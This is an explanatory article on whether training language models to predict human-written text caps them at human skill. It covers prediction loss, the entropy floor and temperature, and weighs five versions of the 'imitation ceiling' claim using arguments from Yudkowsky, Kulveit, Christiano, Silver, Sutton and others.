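# The imitation ceiling from training on human-generated text

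## How a language model learns from human text

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers make one from a neural network, which is a web of simple calculating units with billions of adjustable numbers. They feed the network an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, and keep adjusting the numbers so that the network predicts the writing better.

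The imitation ceiling is the claim that learning to predict human text limits a model to roughly the skill found in that text. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of what the model learns to do and how developers score it.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and predict tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

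Next-token prediction resembles a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it from left to right, hearing the right answer after each miss. In training, a model makes such guesses over trillions of tokens. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers.

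Predicting the next word well takes a surprisingly wide range of knowledge. *Intuitions on language models*, a set of OpenAI slides by Wei, gives several examples. Completing "3 + 8 + 4 =" in an answer key takes arithmetic, and completing "The capital of Azerbaijan is" takes geography. In another example, Iroh goes into the kitchen to make tea, Zuko stands next to him, and the missing last word is the place Zuko then leaves. Choosing "kitchen" over "store" requires keeping track of where the characters are. Wei argues that a large body of text contains millions of such small tasks mixed together, and that the single task of predicting the next word covers all of them.

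### Scoring the predictions

Developers score a model by its prediction loss. For each token that actually came next, they take the probability the model gave to it and compute minus the logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers, and lower is better. Suppose the model gave the three tokens that came next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1:

Losses 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30; average 4.38 ÷ 3 = 1.46; perplexity e^1.46 ≈ 4.3.

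Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Here it is about 4.3, so over these three tokens the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely options. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so it is also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses "loss" and "log-perplexity" for the same quantity, as do most people who publish these figures.

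Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes produce large losses. A token that the model gave probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and a token it gave probability zero has an infinite loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that its perplexity would be infinite. The example shows that loss measures only how well a model predicts a given text.

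With base-2 logarithms, the same three losses are 1, 2 and 3.3 bits. A compression program using the model's predictions could store the three tokens in about that many bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. For this reason, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent.

A model could get a very low loss on its training text by memorising it, so developers keep some text out of training and measure the loss on that. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports the model's loss on code from the company's internal codebase, which the training set did not contain. A lower loss on held-out text means the model has become better at predicting text it has not seen.

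Loss figures from different developers are hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score changes with the test data and with the way a model divides text into tokens. Dividing the same page into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to guess. The figures OpenAI published in November 2026 avoid the problem of differing test data, at least within the company, because they cover 13 models on one fixed held-out set, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

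### The entropy floor

Some words in a text are impossible for anyone to predict. Wei gives the example of a biography that continues "Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student". Someone could predict the name from knowledge of the world and the comma from grammar, but almost nothing earlier in the sentence points to "student".

If half of all writers finish a sentence with "tea" and half with "coffee", the best a model can do is give each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Raising "tea" to 0.6 would lower the loss by 0.18 when a writer chose "tea" but raise it by 0.22 when a writer chose "coffee". Since the two happen equally often, the average loss would rise, and it would keep rising as the probabilities moved further from 0.5.

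The general result has the same form. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) sets it out as an identity:

expected loss = entropy + excess entropy.

The entropy is the average loss of a model whose probabilities exactly match the writers', which is 0.69 in the example. The excess is the additional loss from any mismatch. It can fall to zero but not below, so no model can average a loss below the entropy on a large body of text. This lowest possible loss is called the entropy floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states as a theorem that adding parameters or training data does not change it.

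The floor on the loss depends on how much of the text the model sees. If the next word could be "coffee" or "tea" and an earlier paragraph mentions that the narrator cannot stand coffee, "tea" becomes nearly certain. On average, more preceding text never raises the entropy of the next word. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes this when explaining why loss approaches the floor from above.

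The floor comes from the writers' unpredictability and is not the score of a good human guesser. A person playing Shannon's game cannot beat it either.

Nobody knows exactly where the floor lies for real text. A model's loss alone does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is excess, and according to *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, separating them requires asking people. Researchers usually estimate the floor instead by fitting a curve to the losses of existing models and finding where it levels out. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to publicly released models and estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character of English. The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 0.638. That would leave a gap of about 7 percent, but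 the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and the paper also reruns its analysis with the floor as high as Kimi's score.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of next-token prediction on a huge collection of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Continuing text already lets the model answer some questions. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", a good base model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because its training text contains many questions followed by answers.

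All later training is called post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. The first, instruction tuning, is still next-token prediction, but on requests paired with suitable responses. In the second, preference alignment, people or another model pick the better of two responses, and training makes the chosen one more likely. The third, reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear right answer, strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, whether or not a person ever wrote anything like it.

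According to Raschka, pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. OpenAI's evidence from GPT-4 fits this view. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the version further trained on human feedback did equally well on average. However, the test covered only one model and one type of question, and it was done before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a major part of training.

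Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that prediction loss describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz says this leaves out "at least half the picture".

### Drawing text from a model

A model that gives probabilities can also write. The program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, asks the model for a new set of probabilities, and repeats. How it picks depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, so a token with probability 0.08 comes up about 8 times in 100. Near temperature 0 it almost always takes the likeliest token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the difference with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words:

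| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The network gives each word a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. This raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power of one over the temperature. At temperature 1, "all" is about 1.35 times as likely as "the". At 0.1, that ratio is raised to the tenth power, so "all" becomes 20 times as likely.

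Always choosing the most likely token produces generic and often repetitive text. Sampling at temperature 1 lets in too many odd choices because, although each rare token is unlikely, there are a great many of them. Most systems use a setting somewhere in between. Temperature matters for the imitation ceiling because a perfect predictor would reproduce its writers' habits, including their mistakes, in their true proportions at temperature 1 but not at lower temperatures.

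### Scale, and why GPT-4 is the reference point

Researchers describe a model's scale with three connected quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, data is the number of training tokens, and compute is the total calculation used in training, which is roughly proportional to the product of the other two. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that parameters and data should each grow with the square root of compute. A developer with a hundred times the compute should therefore train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

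Loss falls along a regular curve as training compute increases. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss by fitting the formula L(C) = aC^b + c only to smaller models, which were trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Here C is compute, b is negative, and c is an estimate of the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

Individual skills improve much less regularly than loss does. Wei sorted 202 benchmark tasks by how performance changed with scale. Performance improved smoothly on 29 percent of the tasks and stayed flat on 22 percent. Another 33 percent showed what Wei calls emergent abilities, which appear abruptly once models are large enough. A smooth drop in loss is therefore weak evidence about any particular skill.

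GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual point of comparison for later models, partly because it stayed ahead for so long. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability, found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

GPT-4 performed within the human range, which makes it a useful baseline for claims about human limits. It scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 percent, and it reached about the 88th percentile on the law school admission test. It did poorly on problems whose solutions take many dependent steps. Its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the 5th percentile, and it solved 3 of 45 hard problems on the programming site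 LeetCode. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so outsiders can only estimate how much larger any later model is.

Pretraining rewards only a close match with what people wrote. A model that reached the entropy floor would give every continuation exactly the probability that human writers give it, and it is not obvious where skill beyond theirs would come from.

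## Five different claims about a human limit

People have drawn several different conclusions from that puzzle, often under the same name. The best-known statement of the ceiling is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who developed the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. They write that imitating people "in isolation" likely cannot reach superhuman intelligence "across many important topics and tasks". This cautious wording leaves room for imitation combined with something else, and for topics where imitation alone might be enough.

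The name "imitation ceiling" is used for five different claims. Three are based on the contents of existing text, the way people reward a model's attempts, and the recent pace of progress. The other two are about prediction itself and the text an imitator produces. Evidence against one claim does not necessarily weaken the others.

### Task: predicting people takes no more than human skill

People wrote the training text, so human skill was enough to produce it. If the skill that produces a text is also enough to predict it, a model could reach the entropy floor with human ability alone, and training would then push it no further.

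The weak point of the Task claim is the "if". A predictor has to work out from the page what the writer already knows he or she means to say next, and the main reply to the claim is that this can take more skill than the writing did. Refuting the claim would require finding a kind of human text that only a more-than-human skill could predict as well as possible. No existing model would need to have that skill, because the claim is about what the task rewards.

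Named defenders of this claim are hard to find. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, remarks that people had written little about whether human performance sets a ceiling for language models.

### Output: a perfect imitator writes no better than its sources

Suppose 30 percent of the answers people write to some question are right. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 makes the writers' mistakes as often as they do, so it too is right 30 percent of the time. Its average grade also matches theirs under any other way of grading text. This holds even if the model is far more capable than the writers, because sampling from accurate predictions of their mistakes reproduces those mistakes.

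Cunningham gets a similar result from a small mathematical model of a person who learns about the world and a computer that learns from what the person writes. Suppose an apple weighs 300 grams and a pear weighs 100. A person who knows only that they weigh 400 grams together guesses 200 grams each. A computer that reads the person's note and starts from the same assumptions will also guess 200 each, so both will wrongly say the fruits weigh the same.

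Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a popular version of the claim in a 2024 post quoted on Willison's blog. He suggested that people who "ask an AI" should think of it as asking "the average data labeler" on the internet. Developers pay labellers to write or rate responses, so his remark is about a much smaller group than the writers of the pretraining text. Karpathy was describing the models of the day and did not argue that imitation could never do better.

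A perfect imitator at temperature 1 does exactly as well, on average, as the people it imitates. This is simple arithmetic that no experiment could overturn, but it may not hold for actual models, which imitate imperfectly, usually run at lower temperatures, and answer people who ask for good work instead of typical work. A fair test would be to train a model only on the work of people whose skill is known and see whether its work is better than theirs.

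### Knowledge: discoveries are not in the text

Silver and Sutton argue that existing human data cannot capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand. Text written before a discovery does not, by definition, report it. But the conclusion that a model trained on that text cannot make the discovery also requires assuming that a model can produce only what its text already reports.

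That assumption is doubtful for theorems. A theorem follows from axioms, and the axioms are in the text, so enough reasoning could reach it without any new information. But existing text may not determine the mass of an undiscovered particle. Sutton made a similar distinction in *Richard Sutton* (2025), when the podcaster Patel raised the example of a language model winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like computation or planning, whereas people and machines have to learn about the physical world from the consequences of what they do.

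Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, places the limit at inventing hypotheses. *LLMs can't jump* starts from Einstein's description of discovery as a cycle of jumping from experience to axioms and then deducing their consequences. Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly do the deductive work of general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but he thinks the bottleneck is finding those assumptions. Nobody can deduce them, because they are premises, and Einstein had too little data to infer them from repeated observation. Zahavy argues that finding them therefore takes abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain the facts, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. The example of relativity supports the point that discovery takes more than deduction and pattern-finding, but it does not show that models trained on text are limited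 to those two.

The sociologist Harry Collins wrote *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* a few days after OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in mathematics. Collins accepts that computers make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where the rules are fixed or someone has already cleaned the data, such as in chess, mathematics and protein folding. He argues that frontier science also requires deciding what counts as data, which takes a community of scientists who invent new language as they meet new problems.

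His argument is therefore compatible with AI solving mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes. Such successes are weak evidence about what imitation alone can achieve, because developers now train their models with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver imagines releasing a language model in a world where people believe the earth is flat. Unless the model could interact with the real world, he says, it would remain a flat-earther even if it kept improving its own code. Silver has a stake in the argument because his company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised $1.1 billion to build systems that learn by trial and error.

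The thought experiment works best if the flat-earthers wrote down only their opinions. If they also kept ships' logs and records of eclipses, their text would contain evidence against their theory. Cunningham suggests that a model trained on astronomical records could detect a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, though he knows of no clear-cut case of a language model surpassing people in this way.

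The clearest refutation of the Knowledge claim would be a model making a discovery after training only on text from before that discovery, with no reinforcement learning.

### Judgement: people cannot reward what they fail to appreciate

This claim concerns preference alignment, the stage of post-training that relies on human raters. Silver and Sutton call such ratings "prejudgement" because the rater decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. If a strategy is better than the raters realise, they give it a low score and training makes it rarer. Silver and Sutton write that this usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling". They use their strongest language about human ratings and are more cautious about imitation in general.

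They propose grounded rewards instead, which depend on what actually happens. People can supply these too. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty is giving a grounded reward, while an expert who scores the recipe on paper is prejudging it.

The ceiling from training on human ratings may be well above the level at which people write, because people can often recognise good work they could not produce. Cunningham cites an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. Cunningham notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because it is unclear whether the human writers were trying to meet the raters' standards.

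Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, so a model can learn a standard more reliable than any single rater's. Mistakes that all the raters share do not cancel out, so the Judgement claim is most convincing where experts agree and are wrong, as when they all take a strong Go move for a blunder. The claim would be false if a model rewarded only by human opinion came to favour strategies that its raters consistently marked down and that later proved better.

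### Trend: the gains fade near human level

Silver and Sutton also write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figure or citation for this. Sutton went further at the World AI Conference in July 2026. According to Jin (2026), in the Chinese-language article *The Father of Reinforcement Learning*, he said that the method of transferring knowledge from people to machines has now reached its limit, partly because developers have used up many of the best sources of text.

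This claim doesn't depend on what prediction could teach in principle. A perfect predictor might be far more capable than any person, but building anything close to one could take more compute than anyone can obtain. The loss formula from the first section, L(C) = aC^b + c, shows how this could happen. Halving the part of the loss above the floor c takes 2^(1/|b|) times as much compute. If b were −0.1, each halving would take about a thousand times as much compute as the one before.

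That formula has no term for human skill, so a slowdown is not by itself evidence of a human limit. A shortage of text would also slow progress, whatever level models had reached. If there were a ceiling near human level, gains would shrink on skills where models already match good human writers but continue on others.

Benchmarks can also create a false ceiling. Cunningham notes that many of them treat human answers as correct. A model would lose marks on these for giving the right answer where the human answer is wrong.

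Refuting the Trend claim would require evidence that base models larger than GPT-4 keep improving at the earlier rate on skills where GPT-4 already matched capable people. The comparison has to use base models because post-training adds its own gains.

### Sutton's objection about goals

Sutton also argues that language models learn what a person did in some situation but never find out what happened as a result. This objection is not about how skilled they can become. He told Patel that such a model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and the learner can check its beliefs against the reward it gets.

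Patel replied that the model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton did not accept this, because predicting the tokens does not influence them. Patel also suggested that imitation could give a model sensible first guesses, which it could then improve through experience. Sutton rejected that too, because he thinks prior knowledge has to be about something that can turn out to be true or false, and that pretraining offers no such thing.

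He was still making the objection in 2026. Jin reports him arguing that language models have no reward signal and so cannot judge their own behaviour or check facts for themselves. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls having a goal a central part of the mind. According to the episode's summary, he estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Silver made a related complaint to an audience in Heidelberg. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, quotes him as saying that giving a machine existing human knowledge does not answer "the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

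Pretraining does supply a correct answer to every guess, but Sutton is right that the answer is a fact about the text. If a book gives the wrong date for a battle, the correct prediction is that wrong date. Pretraining rewards a true statement over a common error only to the extent that people write the true one more often.

But this does not limit what a model can learn. To predict well, it may need to know both the right date and which writers tend to get it wrong. The objection is also much weaker once a model receives further training through reinforcement learning with grounded rewards, as Sutton partly accepts.

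According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He says that ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step, but that some systems have it, including AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He calls such systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery".

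That is hard to reconcile with his statement to Patel that starting from human knowledge has always turned out to be bad in practice. Claude Code runs on language models that were first trained to imitate human text.

### Which human?

Several of these claims compare a model with "human" skill, and the result can depend on which humans are meant. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Jason Collins looked at the data behind a comparison of physicians and ChatGPT answering patients' questions. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. One person asked what a friend's mother, who needed a liver transplant but had no insurance, should do. The physician replied that she would also need expensive medicine for life after the surgery, and asked why she had no insurance.

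Suppose a model answers the same question by explaining how to apply for public insurance and whom to contact at a transplant centre. Its answer is easily better than that reply, but it may not beat a social worker who arranges transplants for a living. It would have a harder time still against a surgeon, a social worker and a benefits lawyer working together. Given a year, any one of the three could phone every transplant centre in the country and find out which would take her, and that information may not be in any text written beforehand. Whether the model's answer is superhuman or well short of that depends on which human standard is used.

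Cunningham makes some of these comparisons precise with four definitions of superhuman performance, all using squared error, the square of the distance between an answer and the truth. Take an invented case in which three doctors and a model estimate how many days two patients will need to recover, one from a knee operation and one from a heart operation:

| | Knee | Heart | Average squared error |
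|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Knee surgeon | 40 | 48 | 72 |
| Heart surgeon | 52 | 60 | 72 |
| General practitioner | 46 | 66 | 36 |
| Mean of the three doctors' answers | 46 | 58 | 20 |
| Model | 45 | 55 | 25 |

The doctors' errors average 60 and the model's error is 25, so the model is superhuman in Cunningham's weak sense, meaning better than the typical individual. It is also superhuman in his strong sense, because it beats the best single doctor, the general practitioner, whose error is 36. It is not superhuman in his medium sense, because the mean of everyone's answers has an error of 20. Nor is it superhuman in his super-strong sense, which compares it with the best person for each question, because here the two surgeons would have zero error.

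Cunningham thinks imitation can easily lead to superhuman performance in every sense except the super-strong one, which he considers the most interesting. The Task claim also depends on whose skill counts as human. Predicting both a page of topology and a page of Catalan poetry takes more knowledge than the typical writer has, and probably more than any single writer has, so the claim is only worth arguing about if "human skill" means the skill of the best writer on each subject.

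His definitions do not specify how long the person has to answer. The physicians wrote a sentence or two, while a textbook chapter on the same disease might take its author months. Anyone claiming that a model is above or below human level should specify both the person and the time allowed.

On some tasks, a model has little room to surpass people because people set the standard. Cunningham argues that a sentence means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so a model can be more consistent than individual readers but can hardly understand the sentence better than readers as a group.

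### How the claims come apart

Human-level skill is no barrier to discovery, since people make discoveries with it. A perfect imitator of mathematicians would prove new theorems about as often as they do, and developers could run thousands of copies of it. The Task and Output claims could both be true of such a model while the Knowledge claim was false. Each of the five could also be true by itself:

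| Claim | Who makes it | How it could be true while the others are false |
|---|---|---|
| **Task:** predicting people takes no more than human skill | No clear defender | A model that combines every writer's skills writes better than any of them and makes discoveries |
| **Output:** an imitator writes no better than its sources | Karpathy, in a popular form | Prediction takes more than human skill, but the model uses it to reproduce its writers' mistakes along with their occasional discoveries |
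| **Knowledge:** discoveries are not in the text | Silver and Sutton; Zahavy and Harry Collins, in narrower forms | A model outdoes every writer on existing knowledge but cannot find out what only a new experiment would reveal |
| **Judgement:** people cannot reward what they fail to appreciate | Silver and Sutton | Pretraining has no human limit, but raters mark down good ideas that they do not understand |
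| **Trend:** gains from larger pretraining fade near human level | Silver and Sutton, who report a slowdown | Nothing limits a model in principle, but further gains cost more than developers can afford |

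## Does predicting people require more skill than people have?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, made the best-known case against the Task claim. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of every text on the internet. Does the job stop getting harder at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of that text? He thinks it does not, and his reasons fit into four steps:

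1. Training scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A different token that would have been just as plausible earns nothing.
2. The writer often had an easy route to that token. He or she already knew the answer, saw what happened, made something up, or spent days on the sentence.
3. The predictor has no such route, so working out the token can take more skill than writing it did.
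4. A model with exactly human skill would therefore still have loss left to remove, and training would keep pushing it to improve.

People agree on the scoring rule but disagree about how large the writer's advantage is and whether training could improve a real model enough for the difference to matter.

### Where the writer has the easier job

Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote "8051 = 83 × 97" picked two primes and multiplied them, which takes a minute with a pencil. Predicting what follows "8051 =" requires finding the factors, and someone trying primes in order would reach 83 on the twenty-third try. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but no known method could recover them from the product in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers.

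The product determines the factors, so their digits add nothing to the entropy floor. To reach the floor on this page, a model would have to factor numbers that nobody can factor. Taken strictly, this one page refutes the Task claim, but how much that matters is still an open question.

Yudkowsky also uses hashes as an example. A hash function turns any text into a short string of random-looking characters, and is designed to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone can post the hash of a phrase, followed by the phrase itself. A predictor reading from left to right then has to predict the phrase from its hash.

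The popular function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, each with 16 possibilities. Suppose the writer picked the phrase at random from a list of a million that the model also knows. The total loss then comes out as follows, in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones:

| | Hash | Phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that treats the hash as noise | 177.4 | 13.8 | 191.3 |
| Perfect predictor | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 |

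The perfect predictor does so much better because only a million different hashes can occur. To use that fact, it has to compute all million of them while it reads.

In an exchange under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter pointed out that a program that only had to write realistic pairs of a hash and its phrase could do it easily. It could choose a phrase privately, compute the hash, and write the hash first. A network trained to predict the next token cannot tell which phrase the writer chose, so it does best by giving every hash character its usual frequency. As a result, the pairs it writes itself do not match. Another commenter objected that even a minute improvement in the chance of guessing the right hash lowers the loss a little. The first replied that in practice the gain is too small to move the network away from the usual frequencies.

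In both examples, the outcome appears on the page before what produced it. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, generalized the point. Texts often start with the outcome, as a match report starts with the score, and then the predictor has to reason backwards. If text always ran in causal order, a predictor would only need to repeat the writer's steps.

Yudkowsky's less exotic examples, science papers and news stories, matter more in practice because the internet holds far more of them than tables of prime factors. The scientist who writes a results section has run the experiment and copies down the numbers, but the predictor has only the introduction and the methods. These never fully determine the result, and the remaining uncertainty is part of the entropy floor, so even a perfect predictor could only give the best odds that the evidence allows. Anyone who could do that in every field would forecast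 experiments better than the experts do. News stories are similar, because the reporter has learned what happened that day and the predictor has to forecast it.

Predicting a mistake, such as the wrong date for a battle, is also harder than making it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who accurately portrays a person's errors without being error-prone herself.

People also work on some texts for days, while the model has to predict each token in one pass through its network. Yudkowsky put that pass at 200 steps for GPT-4, "or however many layers it's got". An answer key may print "Exercise 14: 391" without the working. To give 391 a high probability, a model must do something equivalent to the working within that pass.

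Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person inventing nonsense words, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Inventing them takes no skill, but a mind that had read the speaker's entire social media history and could predict "mongo" with 20 percent probability would be doing something far harder. He adds that GPTs are not at that level.

### Text records more than its writers

Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* starts from the reasoning behind the Task claim. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it does not appear in the training text, and predicting that text never requires it.

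Nardo argues that people are only the last step in the process that produces text. Stockfish, a free chess program, plays far better than any person. If the training text contains games that Stockfish played against itself, a model that predicted the moves perfectly would have to choose moves as Stockfish does, even if a person typed up the record. Nardo suggests testing a model by showing it the opening of a game labelled as one between two Stockfish engines, playing whatever move it predicts, adding the reply, and repeating. Nardo does not say that any language model would pass, and allows that the network design may be unable to contain a strong chess engine, but argues that human authorship of the text does not rule out passing.

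The example depends on an engine having produced the games. A commenter called titotal expects that a model trained only on human games would learn human chess and lose badly to Stockfish, however much compute it had. This is a version of the Output claim, which is about what an imitator produces. The commenter agrees that the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the moves of a world champion at his best.

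A defender of the ceiling could object that Stockfish's moves are not really human text. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example in which people wrote every word, and credits it to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write notes on patients with a new disease that none of them understands. Bat farmers arrive with a cough and develop a fever some days later. The doctors only record what they see, but a model predicting "spikes a fever" from the first half of the notes does better if it has worked out how the disease behaves.

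An epidemiologist who read all the notes might work it out too. So the example requires more understanding than the writers had, but not necessarily more than any person could have. Results sections are a stronger case because, as a commenter on Nardo's post remarks, if people could predict them, "they wouldn't have needed to run the experiment". The same commenter suggests records of stock prices, where zero loss would take extraordinary ability. But prices depend on events that no earlier text reveals, so the lowest achievable loss must be well above zero.

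Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude learned a trivial skill for predicting text that the text's writers didn't need. When text has a fixed line width, the writer's software breaks the lines. To predict the breaks, a model has to count the characters on the current line and compare the count with the expected line length. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how Claude does this. Its network represents the position on the line as a point on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and it compares two positions by rotating the curves. A separate dimension for every possible count would use up too much of the network, and a single dimension would be too coarse.

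### What a hard task shows about the learner

Yudkowsky ended with the bolder claim that GPT-4's training task is harder than being a human. He called this "naked mathematical truth", though he granted that GPT-4 was still not as smart as a human in many ways. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that predicting internet text does not cap a model at human level, but he thought Yudkowsky's comparison was wrong.

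Kulveit objects that comparing text prediction with being human compares unlike things. Predicting text is a task, which a system can do well or badly, while being human describes a level of performance at other tasks. Brains also learn partly by prediction. Alexander describes the theory of predictive coding, in which the brain constantly guesses its next sensation and adjusts when it guesses wrong. On this theory, a child learns addition partly because it helps predict the teacher's next word. Guessing every future sensation perfectly would also require understanding everything that can be understood. Kulveit gives the example of a friend whose job was to analyse the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson.

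A fair comparison therefore must state how well each task has to be done. People see well enough to live as people but would fail at predicting text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 would fail at living as a person. Neither failure shows that one is smarter than the other. Kulveit gives the example of a phone, which can store a 50,000-digit number that no person could remember, yet nobody concludes that the phone is smarter.

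Kulveit's second objection concerns what a hard task teaches. People and models both have limited resources, so what they learn depends on how they use them. In Kulveit's example, human drives lead some people to try to predict lottery numbers, which nobody can do, and the attempt reveals nothing about how clever they are. Someone in the same discussion defended Yudkowsky by noting that training alters a network after every bad guess, while no one performs brain surgery on a person who guesses wrong. A commenter replied that brains do change a little when they mispredict, and that being given a hard task isn't enough to make anyone smarter. The commenter offered readers a million dollars for proving within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, and asked whether the offer had made them smarter.

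Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, made a similar point with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by playing at random. The skill a model needs depends on the score it reaches, and Christiano thought that matching GPT-4's loss was probably much easier than matching human performance on human tasks.

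Kulveit also divided human mistakes into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to repeat the faulty reasoning behind it, which takes only ordinary human skill. Random mistakes are as unpredictable as lottery numbers, so a sensible learner would not try to predict them. This answers the "mongo" example, because if nothing in the available text determines which nonsense word comes next, the uncertainty is part of the entropy floor and a model does not need to remove it.

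Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering one specific argument, that a model trained to imitate people cannot become smarter than they are. He claimed that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". Kulveit agreed that the imitation argument is wrong but still objected to the step about difficulty. In the later reviews under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a reader suggested that Yudkowsky's sentence means only that the task leaves room for better-than-human performance, as chess and computing the digits of pi do, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. Another reviewer accused him of defending a modest claim while advertising a grand one, and thought Nardo's post argued the sound part of the case better.

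Human-level skill is not enough to reach the entropy floor, and training keeps rewarding improvement beyond that level. The argument does not establish how far a particular model will get.

Christiano also asked how much of a model's skill is copied from human reasoning, which its loss does not show. A model could forecast a news event directly, or it could write out how a person would reason about the event and use that person's conclusion. If the second method works better, much of the model's useful thinking is copied from the human reasoning in its training text, and the model is capable for the same reasons people are. Christiano expected models to have both kinds of skill, with direct forecasts better in some ways because models pick up a feel for news stories that people lack. He also expected that a model close to the limit would be capable enough not to need the human steps, but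 that AI would transform the world long before then. Kulveit also guessed that GPT-4's abilities came partly from copying and partly from methods it had found itself.

### How small the reward can be

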